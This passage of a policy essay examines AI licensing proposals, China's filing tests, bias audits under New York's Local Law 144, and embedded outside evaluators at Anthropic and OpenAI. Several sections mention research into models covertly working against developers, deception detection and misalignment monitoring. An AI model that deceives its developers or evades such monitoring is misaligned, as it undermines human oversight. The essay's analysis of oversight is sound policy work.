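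The article does not resolve this. In places it limits licensing to high-risk AI, following the EU's list, which includes employment. Elsewhere it proposes applying the requirements to all AI systems before they are sold. The narrower reading would work reasonably well for the applicant, because the screening product would need its own licence and the software firm would have to show how the product treats career gaps. The firm would probably need test results from the model's provider, so licensing would put some pressure on the provider through its customers.

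A law could also license the model with conditions, such as a ban on using it for recruitment outside a separately licensed product. Medicine shows the limits of such conditions. The FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses, but doctors may legally prescribe it for others, and many do. A model provider would find it even harder to know how its customers' customers use the model.

### Licensing for public safety

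A second group of proposals aims to prevent disasters and attaches the licence to the model. Twenty-four researchers, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) about highly capable models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They thought self-regulation would probably be insufficient and suggested two main ways to enforce safety standards. A supervisory authority could penalise companies that break the standards, or the government could license the deployment of such models and potentially their development.

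They gave three reasons for concern that together support acting early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, companies struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. The last is the best argument for licensing development as well as release, because if somebody steals a model during training, a later decision to refuse its release comes too late.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards that include risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, rules that link a model's release to its assessed risk, and continued monitoring. The EU's Code of Practice now contains much the same measures. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. That is a bigger problem for licensing than for voluntary standards, because a company has to know whether starting a training run would break the law. They also said that such rules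 should complement action on the risks of existing AI, and did not offer them as an answer to biased hiring.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. As well as licensing, the framework called for a right to sue and for human review when AI makes adverse decisions about people.

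Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter to congressional leaders, supported a tiered system similar to the senators'. The two organisations wanted the licensing body to examine bias and discrimination as well as catastrophic risks. Developers would have to show that their systems are fair and safe and that the potential benefits outweigh the risks. An official could try to make that comparison for a hiring tool, but for a general-purpose model it would mean estimating the benefits of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

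Drug regulators make this comparison routinely, which is one reason people propose "an FDA for AI". In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell found that the analogy fits poorly in several places. A drug is a well-defined product, whereas companies keep modifying a model and connecting it to other software. Drug trials measure harms that researchers can mostly anticipate, while some of the feared harms from AI have no agreed probability. AI risks may also spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for the result. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval in future, but thought regulators would first need to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

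### China's filing system

China has a system that works much like licensing for some AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Chinese term means "filing", not "licensing", but in practice a provider must complete the process before launching a chatbot for the general public.

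The provider assesses itself and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The provincial office reviews them first, and then the national office does. A technical document from February 2024 sets unusually specific targets. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had recorded 302 completed filings.

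This shows that a state can process hundreds of applications without halting its AI industry. It is much weaker evidence that licensing makes models safe. The listed risks include discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and occupation, but political content is prominent, and the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values". A model could meet every target and still be able to help with a cyberattack that no question covered.

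To deal with long supply chains, the Chinese system usually lets a company complete a simpler registration with the provincial office if its application is built on a model that has already been through the process. However, the measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they probably would not cover a screening product that only employers use or a model that a company keeps for its own research.

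### The American proposals of 2026

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved towards binding rules during 2026. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained that the company had previously favoured transparency laws because nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. He now thought the risks were clear enough for regulation like the FAA's. Outside testers would check models above a computing threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, but not for discrimination. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

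At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed limiting how fast companies develop new models. The essay rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan would let the government block training as well as releases. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

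The wait addresses a risk that release licences miss. A company could keep a powerful model to itself and use it to build a stronger one, then use that one to build another, before outsiders had examined any of them. Unlike a licence, a wait lets the company proceed once the time is up unless the government has found a reason to stop it.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more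 than a few months apart. Such small gaps help explain why a company would want its rivals bound by the same rule.

In a memo published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman came closer to licensing in one respect. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, under which companies would prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

Congress had not passed any of this by early December, but several bills or drafts would create similar powers.

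| Proposal | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Block the release of certain models it judges unsafe | Under negotiation in September 2026; no published text at that point |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones | Revised bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones | Discussion draft |
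| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Refuse approval, without which a company could not release an advanced model | Senate bill |

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators' draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By the end of September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

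The other three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system, and that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which may help these proposals. But the White House could still resist, as Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

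### Would licences protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

A fixed approval cost does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If approval cost $20 million for each model, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on one application, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the outcome, since it went public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. That is a reason to examine the plan closely, but it doesn't make the plan a bad one.

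Supporters of licensing can answer that the requirement should apply only to the most capable models, which few start-ups could afford to train. Amodei's earlier proposal has a computing threshold for this purpose. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models too, particularly those that people can download and customise. Exempting more small models would weaken Sacks's objection but leave more risks unaddressed.

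Licensing could also lead to the kind of capture that Kaminski warned about, with companies influencing the authority. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest funding the authority through licence fees, as drug companies' fees help to fund the FDA. This would pay for the expertise that regulators lack, but it would also make the authority depend on its applicants for money, which could give them another way to influence it.

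A government could also abuse licensing by approving its friends' models and delaying its critics'. Amodei wants the law to guard against political favouritism and to let officials block models only for the four listed dangers. A narrow list gives officials fewer excuses to punish a company, but it also prevents them from refusing a discriminatory model on that ground.

### What would count as proof

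An applicant can prove that a model is safe only if adequate safety tests exist. Neel Guha and colleagues raised this problem in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examined whether licensing and three other popular proposals were feasible. They doubted that regulators could yet turn broad aims such as safety or fairness into reliable technical standards, and warned that licensing could keep new competitors out.

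Rare failures are hard to rule out, even with a good test. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about *3/n* at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that passed 3,000 tests could fail as often as once in every 1,000 uses. If people used it a million times a day, it could fail up to 1,000 times daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

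The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. For the screening product, an authority could come fairly close to meeting these assumptions by submitting thousands of realistic pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. It has no comparable sample of attempts to start a pandemic or escape human control, so a decision about those risks would rest on whether experts find the provider's reasoning convincing.

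Malgieri and Pasquale accept that their standard may seem too difficult to administer at present, so they would introduce it gradually. An authority could begin with the few properties it knows how to test, as China did. But people might read more into a licence than the tests have shown, a danger it shares with the human oversight that Green criticised. An employer might stop checking a screening product because the model behind it had a government licence, even if the authority had asked only about weapons and cyberattacks.

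Delay also does harm. In his essay proposing an FAA for AI, Amodei complains that a typical new drug takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he wants the process to become much faster. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a process ended, so a licensing authority would have to decide within weeks or months, with less evidence than drug regulators normally demand.

### Models that anyone can copy

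Withdrawing a licence works if the provider runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off. If it has published the weights, other people keep their copies. Refusing a licence has little effect after that, so an authority would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before the release of open weights than for a service the provider controls. The authority would also have to consider what the model could do without its safeguards, since other people may be able to remove them cheaply.

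A strict rule would hurt people who do nothing dangerous. Small companies and researchers use open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so refusing to license those models could strengthen the large providers that Sacks worries about.

A country's licensing rules cannot prevent a developer abroad from publishing a model. The country could forbid domestic companies to use unlicensed models, and could probably enforce this against a software firm that sells to employers. It would have much less success against a criminal with a downloaded copy.

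### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts are suspicious of "prior restraints", which require the government's permission before someone may speak. They have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software, and a district court agreed that the code was speech. Mark and Scher emphasise that the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that machines run, and that the case set no binding precedent.

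They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that it also protects text that people use a model to write. Even so, they expect courts to allow a licensing system for releases if it includes proper procedural safeguards. Restrictions on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

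Malgieri and Pasquale likewise compare licences to parade permits, which serve public safety without regard to the marchers' opinions. They cite a 2021 ruling on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which an Illinois court applied a moderately strict test to a privacy law because the law did not favour any viewpoint. By the same reasoning, a licence that depended on a chatbot's political opinions would be far more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one that depended on its ability to design a pathogen. These arguments would all matter less in the EU, where free expression gives companies less protection from such regulation.

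Of the obstacles to licensing, Mark and Scher worry most about administrative law. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise such an important decision, so an agency could not simply create a licensing system under its existing powers. Even with that authority, the normal process for making rules might be too slow for AI.

### When the authority approves the wrong model

Due process in licensing mainly protects the applicant, here the AI company. A person harmed by an approval is in a much weaker position. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what entitlement a company has to develop a model and when it begins, because the government may owe the company a fair procedure before taking that entitlement away. Under the senators' September draft, a company could challenge a refusal in federal court.

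In the United States, someone who wants a court to overturn an approval must show a concrete injury that the approval caused and that the court could remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it neither prescribed nor used the drug. The rejected job applicant's injury is more personal than the doctors', but the applicant would have to trace it from the employer through the screening product to the model. In EU courts, a person can normally challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly and individually, and being one of many people affected is not enough.

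A licence can even take away people's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device ruled out most claims under state law. A year later the Court allowed a patient to sue over an approved drug, because Congress had written the law on drugs differently. Malgieri and Pasquale want licences to add to existing remedies, so lawmakers would need to state that a licence is no defence. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

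Suing for damages would leave the licence in place. To have it withdrawn, the applicant would have to persuade the authority to reopen the case. The published justification that Malgieri and Pasquale propose would help, because the applicant could point to a particular promise the product had not met. But unless the law obliged the authority to investigate and reply, it could leave the complaint unanswered.

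## Mandatory audits and outside evaluators

Malgieri and Pasquale propose regular audits to support licensing, but a law can also require audits without requiring a licence. Here, an audit means that an outside body examines a provider or model against stated criteria.

What an audit is worth depends mainly on five choices:

- who picks the auditor, and who pays;
- what the auditor may see, which can range from the public version of a product to internal records and unreleased models;
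- what standard the auditor applies;
- what the auditor may publish, and what the company may delete first;
- what follows from a bad finding.

Some of the best evidence on the first choice comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

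Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and instruments to check compliance with it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI safety has neither yet. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Even a perfectly independent auditor could therefore have nothing definite to check. The rejected job applicant's problem is easier to audit, because comparing how a product scores different groups takes only data and some arithmetic.

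### Which audit could find the career-gap penalty

An auditor can examine the model, the company behind it or the product that someone built on it.

| Subject of the audit | What the auditor does | Could it reveal the penalty for career gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Gives it tasks and studies the answers | Possibly, if the tasks include scoring CVs, but the software firm's instructions and scoring scale may change the result |
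| The provider's processes | Reads records, interviews staff and checks whether the company follows its own rules | Only indirectly, by showing whether the provider tests for hiring bias at all |
| The product in use | Compares results for real or invented applicants | Yes, if the auditor looks at career gaps |

Outside evaluators of the leading providers mostly examine models and processes, and they look for catastrophic risks. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally. That kind of assessment has no need to cover CV screening. An audit of the screening product would help the applicant more, and at least one city already requires such audits.

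### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor cannot have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but the company can choose and pay the auditor.

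The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the most successful group. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very low one and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

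A serious problem can also go unnoticed when the ratio is good. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the screening product, which advances 40% of applicants without a career gap but only 10% of those with one.

| Hypothetical applicants | Number | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Men without a career gap | 950 | 380 |
| Men with a career gap | 50 | 5 |
| Women without a career gap | 750 | 300 |
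| Women with a career gap | 250 | 25 |

The product advances 38.5% of the men and 32.5% of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.84. That is acceptable by the usual rule of thumb, even though a career gap cuts anyone's chances of advancing by three quarters. The auditor would find this penalty only by comparing people with and without gaps, which Local Law 144 does not require.

A more basic weakness of the law is that applicants often can't find the audit reports and notices that should be available to them. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or 4.6%, and notices from 13.

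These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached in other ways. An employer that considers the score one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. To an outsider, this employer looks the same as one that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

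Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that good, but the posted audits are probably skewed toward favorable results, because an employer that gets a bad result has an obvious reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that it never needed an audit.

Enforcement has not made up for this. The city department in charge relied largely on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit of the department by the New York State Comptroller. Few applicants will complain about a missing audit if they don't know a machine scored them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

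A law on model providers could avoid some of this by using a trigger that a company cannot easily interpret in its own favor. The EU's computing threshold has many faults, but a provider knows whether its model has passed it. Product rules are harder to write this way, because whether a score "substantially assists" a recruiter depends on how the recruiter uses it. The EU has not solved that problem with outside audits either, since makers of recruitment tools will normally be able to assess their own compliance when the AI Act's rules on those tools take effect in December 2027.

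### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's Altman made a similar promise. The evaluators would check training and internal safeguards as well as finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), six METR staff received workspace and company equipment and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, both of which have less access and weaker rights to publish.

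A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), describes their tasks:

- METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for behaviour that internal tests may have missed.
- Apollo Research investigates whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect it.
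- Goodfire studies the computations inside a model during training.
- Transluce checks whether OpenAI's own safety tests can detect deception and other misconduct.

Goodfire's job includes helping to improve the models, so it is partly an adviser to the company it assesses. Financial auditors face strict limits on advising the companies they audit.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
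| Scale | Six METR staff | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Similar to that of an employee | Limited to what each task needs; sensitive material only on company devices at OpenAI's offices |
| Company's control over reports | Redactions but no veto | Redaction of confidential information, and requests to delay publication |
| Protection against hidden redactions | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether it mattered | Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work; a committee of OpenAI's board can read full reports |

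NPR noted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but still welcomed it, because the four organisations were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

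One advantage of a narrower task is that outsiders can tell whether the evaluators finished it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out in advance what Transluce would assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

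These arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not law. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, and the developer can lawfully answer that it involved none. In the EU, companies that signed the Code of Practice must normally use outside evaluators, and the Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations. Neither the California nor the EU rules give an outsider a permanent place inside a company.

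### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risks from its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In that section, Anthropic argues through eight claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that existing safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from misalignment.

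Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it introduced employee-like access, and under the older terms it could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions.

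Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July 2026 was low, but for a different main reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that this kind of assessment would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than public evidence suggested.

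If the models were safe mainly because of what they could not do, that reassurance will not last as they improve. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this. Jurkovic and colleagues were judging the strength of the evidence, so their criticism was not a finding that the models were misaligned.

METR had reached a similar split verdict before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report that covered the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR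 expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review had some effect on the report, though not on the model.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version of the August report had described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

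The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. An outsider could hardly have worked this out from the public report alone.

The same assessment also showed the limits of access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement where they would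 normally check its reasoning, which is what Cotra warned against.

### Can employees speak to the evaluators?

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records matter and what went wrong, because documents alone rarely make this clear. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can do that.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR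 was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record does not show who is right. A company has good reasons to control who shares its secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably say less, and an evaluator may never learn what it missed. OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessments cover discussions with employees, which may make it clearer which conversations are allowed.

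A law could help by protecting employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

The evaluators themselves may also lack independence. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calls for a much stricter standard. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has lasts only as long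 as Anthropic allows.

METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism, since an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's report far from adequate. The objection about authority is harder to answer because, in Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgement, but only someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or an embarrassed board, can impose consequences.

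### Audits as half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, Neil Richards and two other American legal scholars argue that such consequences are what make a company accountable. In *Against AI Half Measures*, they describe a half measure as an action too weak or indecisive for the risks of AI, often an audit, assessment or certification. They consider these tools necessary but argue that companies have repeatedly turned them into box-ticking. A law that requires nothing more may do harm, they argue, because lawmakers and the public will think the problem is under control.

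Local Law 144 fits this description well because it sets a procedure and a formula and requires publication, but no audit result would force an employer to stop using a tool. Hartzog and colleagues would add substantive rules, including duties of care and loyalty towards the people a system affects, limits on system design, bans on the most dangerous uses, and an individual right to sue.

However, they do not defend individual review rights as the alternative. They also consider giving people more control over their own data a half measure, since individual choices cannot solve structural problems. Their argument resembles Edwards and Veale's transparency fallacy, but it also applies to audits.

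Lawmakers cannot always write the missing standard, though. If Cotra is right that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, a binding limit on that risk would be vague or arbitrary. METR's reviews may then be useful as research into what a standard should contain, even if they don't force any changes. For hiring products, lawmakers can write a standard now. A city could require the auditor to test how tools treat career gaps, set a minimum ratio, and prohibit tools that fall below it without a good job-related reason. The exact minimum would be open to argument, as speed limits are.

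### Giving an outsider the power to stop a release

Another way to give audits consequences is to let the outside examiner stop the company. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose turning embedded evaluators into supervisors. They call an evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish "an auditor." Amodei had compared Anthropic's plan with bank supervision, but they think the plan leaves out three things that make bank supervision work: the bank doesn't pay the supervisor directly, the supervisor can escalate a concern through a known series of steps, and those steps end in a power to act.

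Their supervisor would work roughly as follows:

1. AI companies pay into a common fund, and an independent body uses it to pay the supervisors.
2. A supervisor who finds a problem raises it with a named senior person at the company, then with the board, then with the independent body. Each step has a time limit.
3. If that fails, the supervisor can stop any action on a short published list. The list might include training above a certain amount of computing, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.
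4. The person who holds this power does not report to the company's chief executive, and the company cannot dismiss them.

The companies could set this up by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that long before the United States had a central bank, banks in New York supervised one another through their clearing house, which could suspend or expel a member. The power to stop training or a release would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign would not be at a disadvantage.

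The paper's four authors acknowledge several weaknesses. A company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, so they expect lasting supervision to need legislation. People with the skills to supervise have often worked for the companies or will later. Supervisors can also fail to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, yet the bank still collapsed in 2023. Three of the authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing AI decisions.

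They leave open how much evidence would be needed to stop a release, and METR's October review shows why that is hard to decide. METR thought the risk was probably low but the proof of this was poor. Anthropic could have carried on if the supervisor needed evidence of serious danger, but the same review might have been enough to stop it if the company had to prove that its models were safe, as it would under a licence. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the burden of proof before anybody could know how often the power to stop releases would be used.

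The European Commission already has some of this authority, but it works from outside and normally acts later. The proposed supervisor would do little for the rejected applicant, because none of the listed actions concerns hiring.

### One person's case

Even an excellent audit of the screening product would not show whether the penalty for career gaps caused the applicant's own rejection. In the hypothetical figures above, 300 people had career gaps and the product rejected 270 of them. If it had advanced 40% of the 300, the same rate as everyone else, 120 would have gone through instead of 30. The penalty therefore excluded 90 people, one in three of those rejected. An auditor could be confident of that figure and still not know whether our applicant was among the 90 or the other 180.

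To find out whether the two-year gap in the applicant's CV kept the score below the employer's threshold, someone would have to run the CV through the product again without the gap. This test would not show whether the employer was entitled to consider the gap, which depends on the job and on what the applicant was doing in those years. An audit of the provider's processes would provide even less information about the applicant's case, because it can show that the company tests for bias every month without showing how the model treated any particular person.

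Auditors usually examine a sample, which may not include a particular applicant, and a yearly audit may come long after the employer has filled the post. They report to the company, a regulator or the public rather than to the applicant, often under a duty to keep individual records confidential. Local Law 144 does not require the auditor or the employer to rerun a CV when a rejected applicant asks.

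## Combining provider oversight with individual rights

A law could require both audits of AI products and human review of individual decisions, since neither can replace the other. An auditor can find that a screening product penalises career gaps, and a recruiter can reconsider one applicant's rejection. The European Union has a law that combines the two for social media, and legislators in South Korea and Brazil have written versions for AI. For oversight, these laws often rely on collaborative governance, in which public authorities and the regulated companies develop and apply the rules together.

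### What each side gains from collaborating

The GDPR uses several collaborative instruments:

- impact assessments, in which an organisation planning a risky use of personal data must first describe it, assess the risks and choose safeguards, and must consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain;
- codes of conduct, which an industry association drafts, a regulator approves and an accredited body monitors;
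- certification, in which an accredited body or a regulator checks a company's data processing against approved criteria and issues a certificate for up to three years.

A privacy law can omit most of these measures. Bronstein (2022) found that South Africa's law adopted the GDPR's command-and-control features but has no equivalent of its impact assessments or certification.

Regulators rarely know enough about a new technology to write detailed rules for it. Working with companies gives regulators access to what the companies know, and companies may follow a rule more willingly if they helped to write it. But the companies can also use their influence to steer the rules towards what they already do, or produce the required documents and change nothing else. For example, an employer could write a long impact assessment of its screening product without anyone testing how the product scores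 career gaps.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri see the impact assessment as a link between systemic oversight and individual rights. The employer has to examine the whole system, and they argue that the assessment should also count as one of the safeguards Article 22 requires. The employer could then use what it learned about career gaps in the explanations it gives applicants. But the duty falls on the employer, which may know very little about the underlying model.

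### Kaminski's case for having both

Kaminski's argument in *Binary Governance* has roughly six steps:

1. People want to regulate automated decisions for three reasons: to respect the person, to make sure that decisions rest on legitimate grounds, and to reduce errors and bias.
2. Systemic oversight suits errors and bias, because someone has to correct the system that produces them.
3. Only individual rights can fully serve the other two aims.
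4. Collaborative governance is a good way to provide the systemic oversight, since it draws on companies' knowledge and can change how they make decisions internally.
5. Collaborative governance fails unless companies and regulators also answer to the public and to the people affected.
6. The GDPR mostly leaves outsiders out of the collaboration, so individual rights have to supply some of that public scrutiny.

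If all this is right, even someone who cares only about reducing errors needs individual rights.

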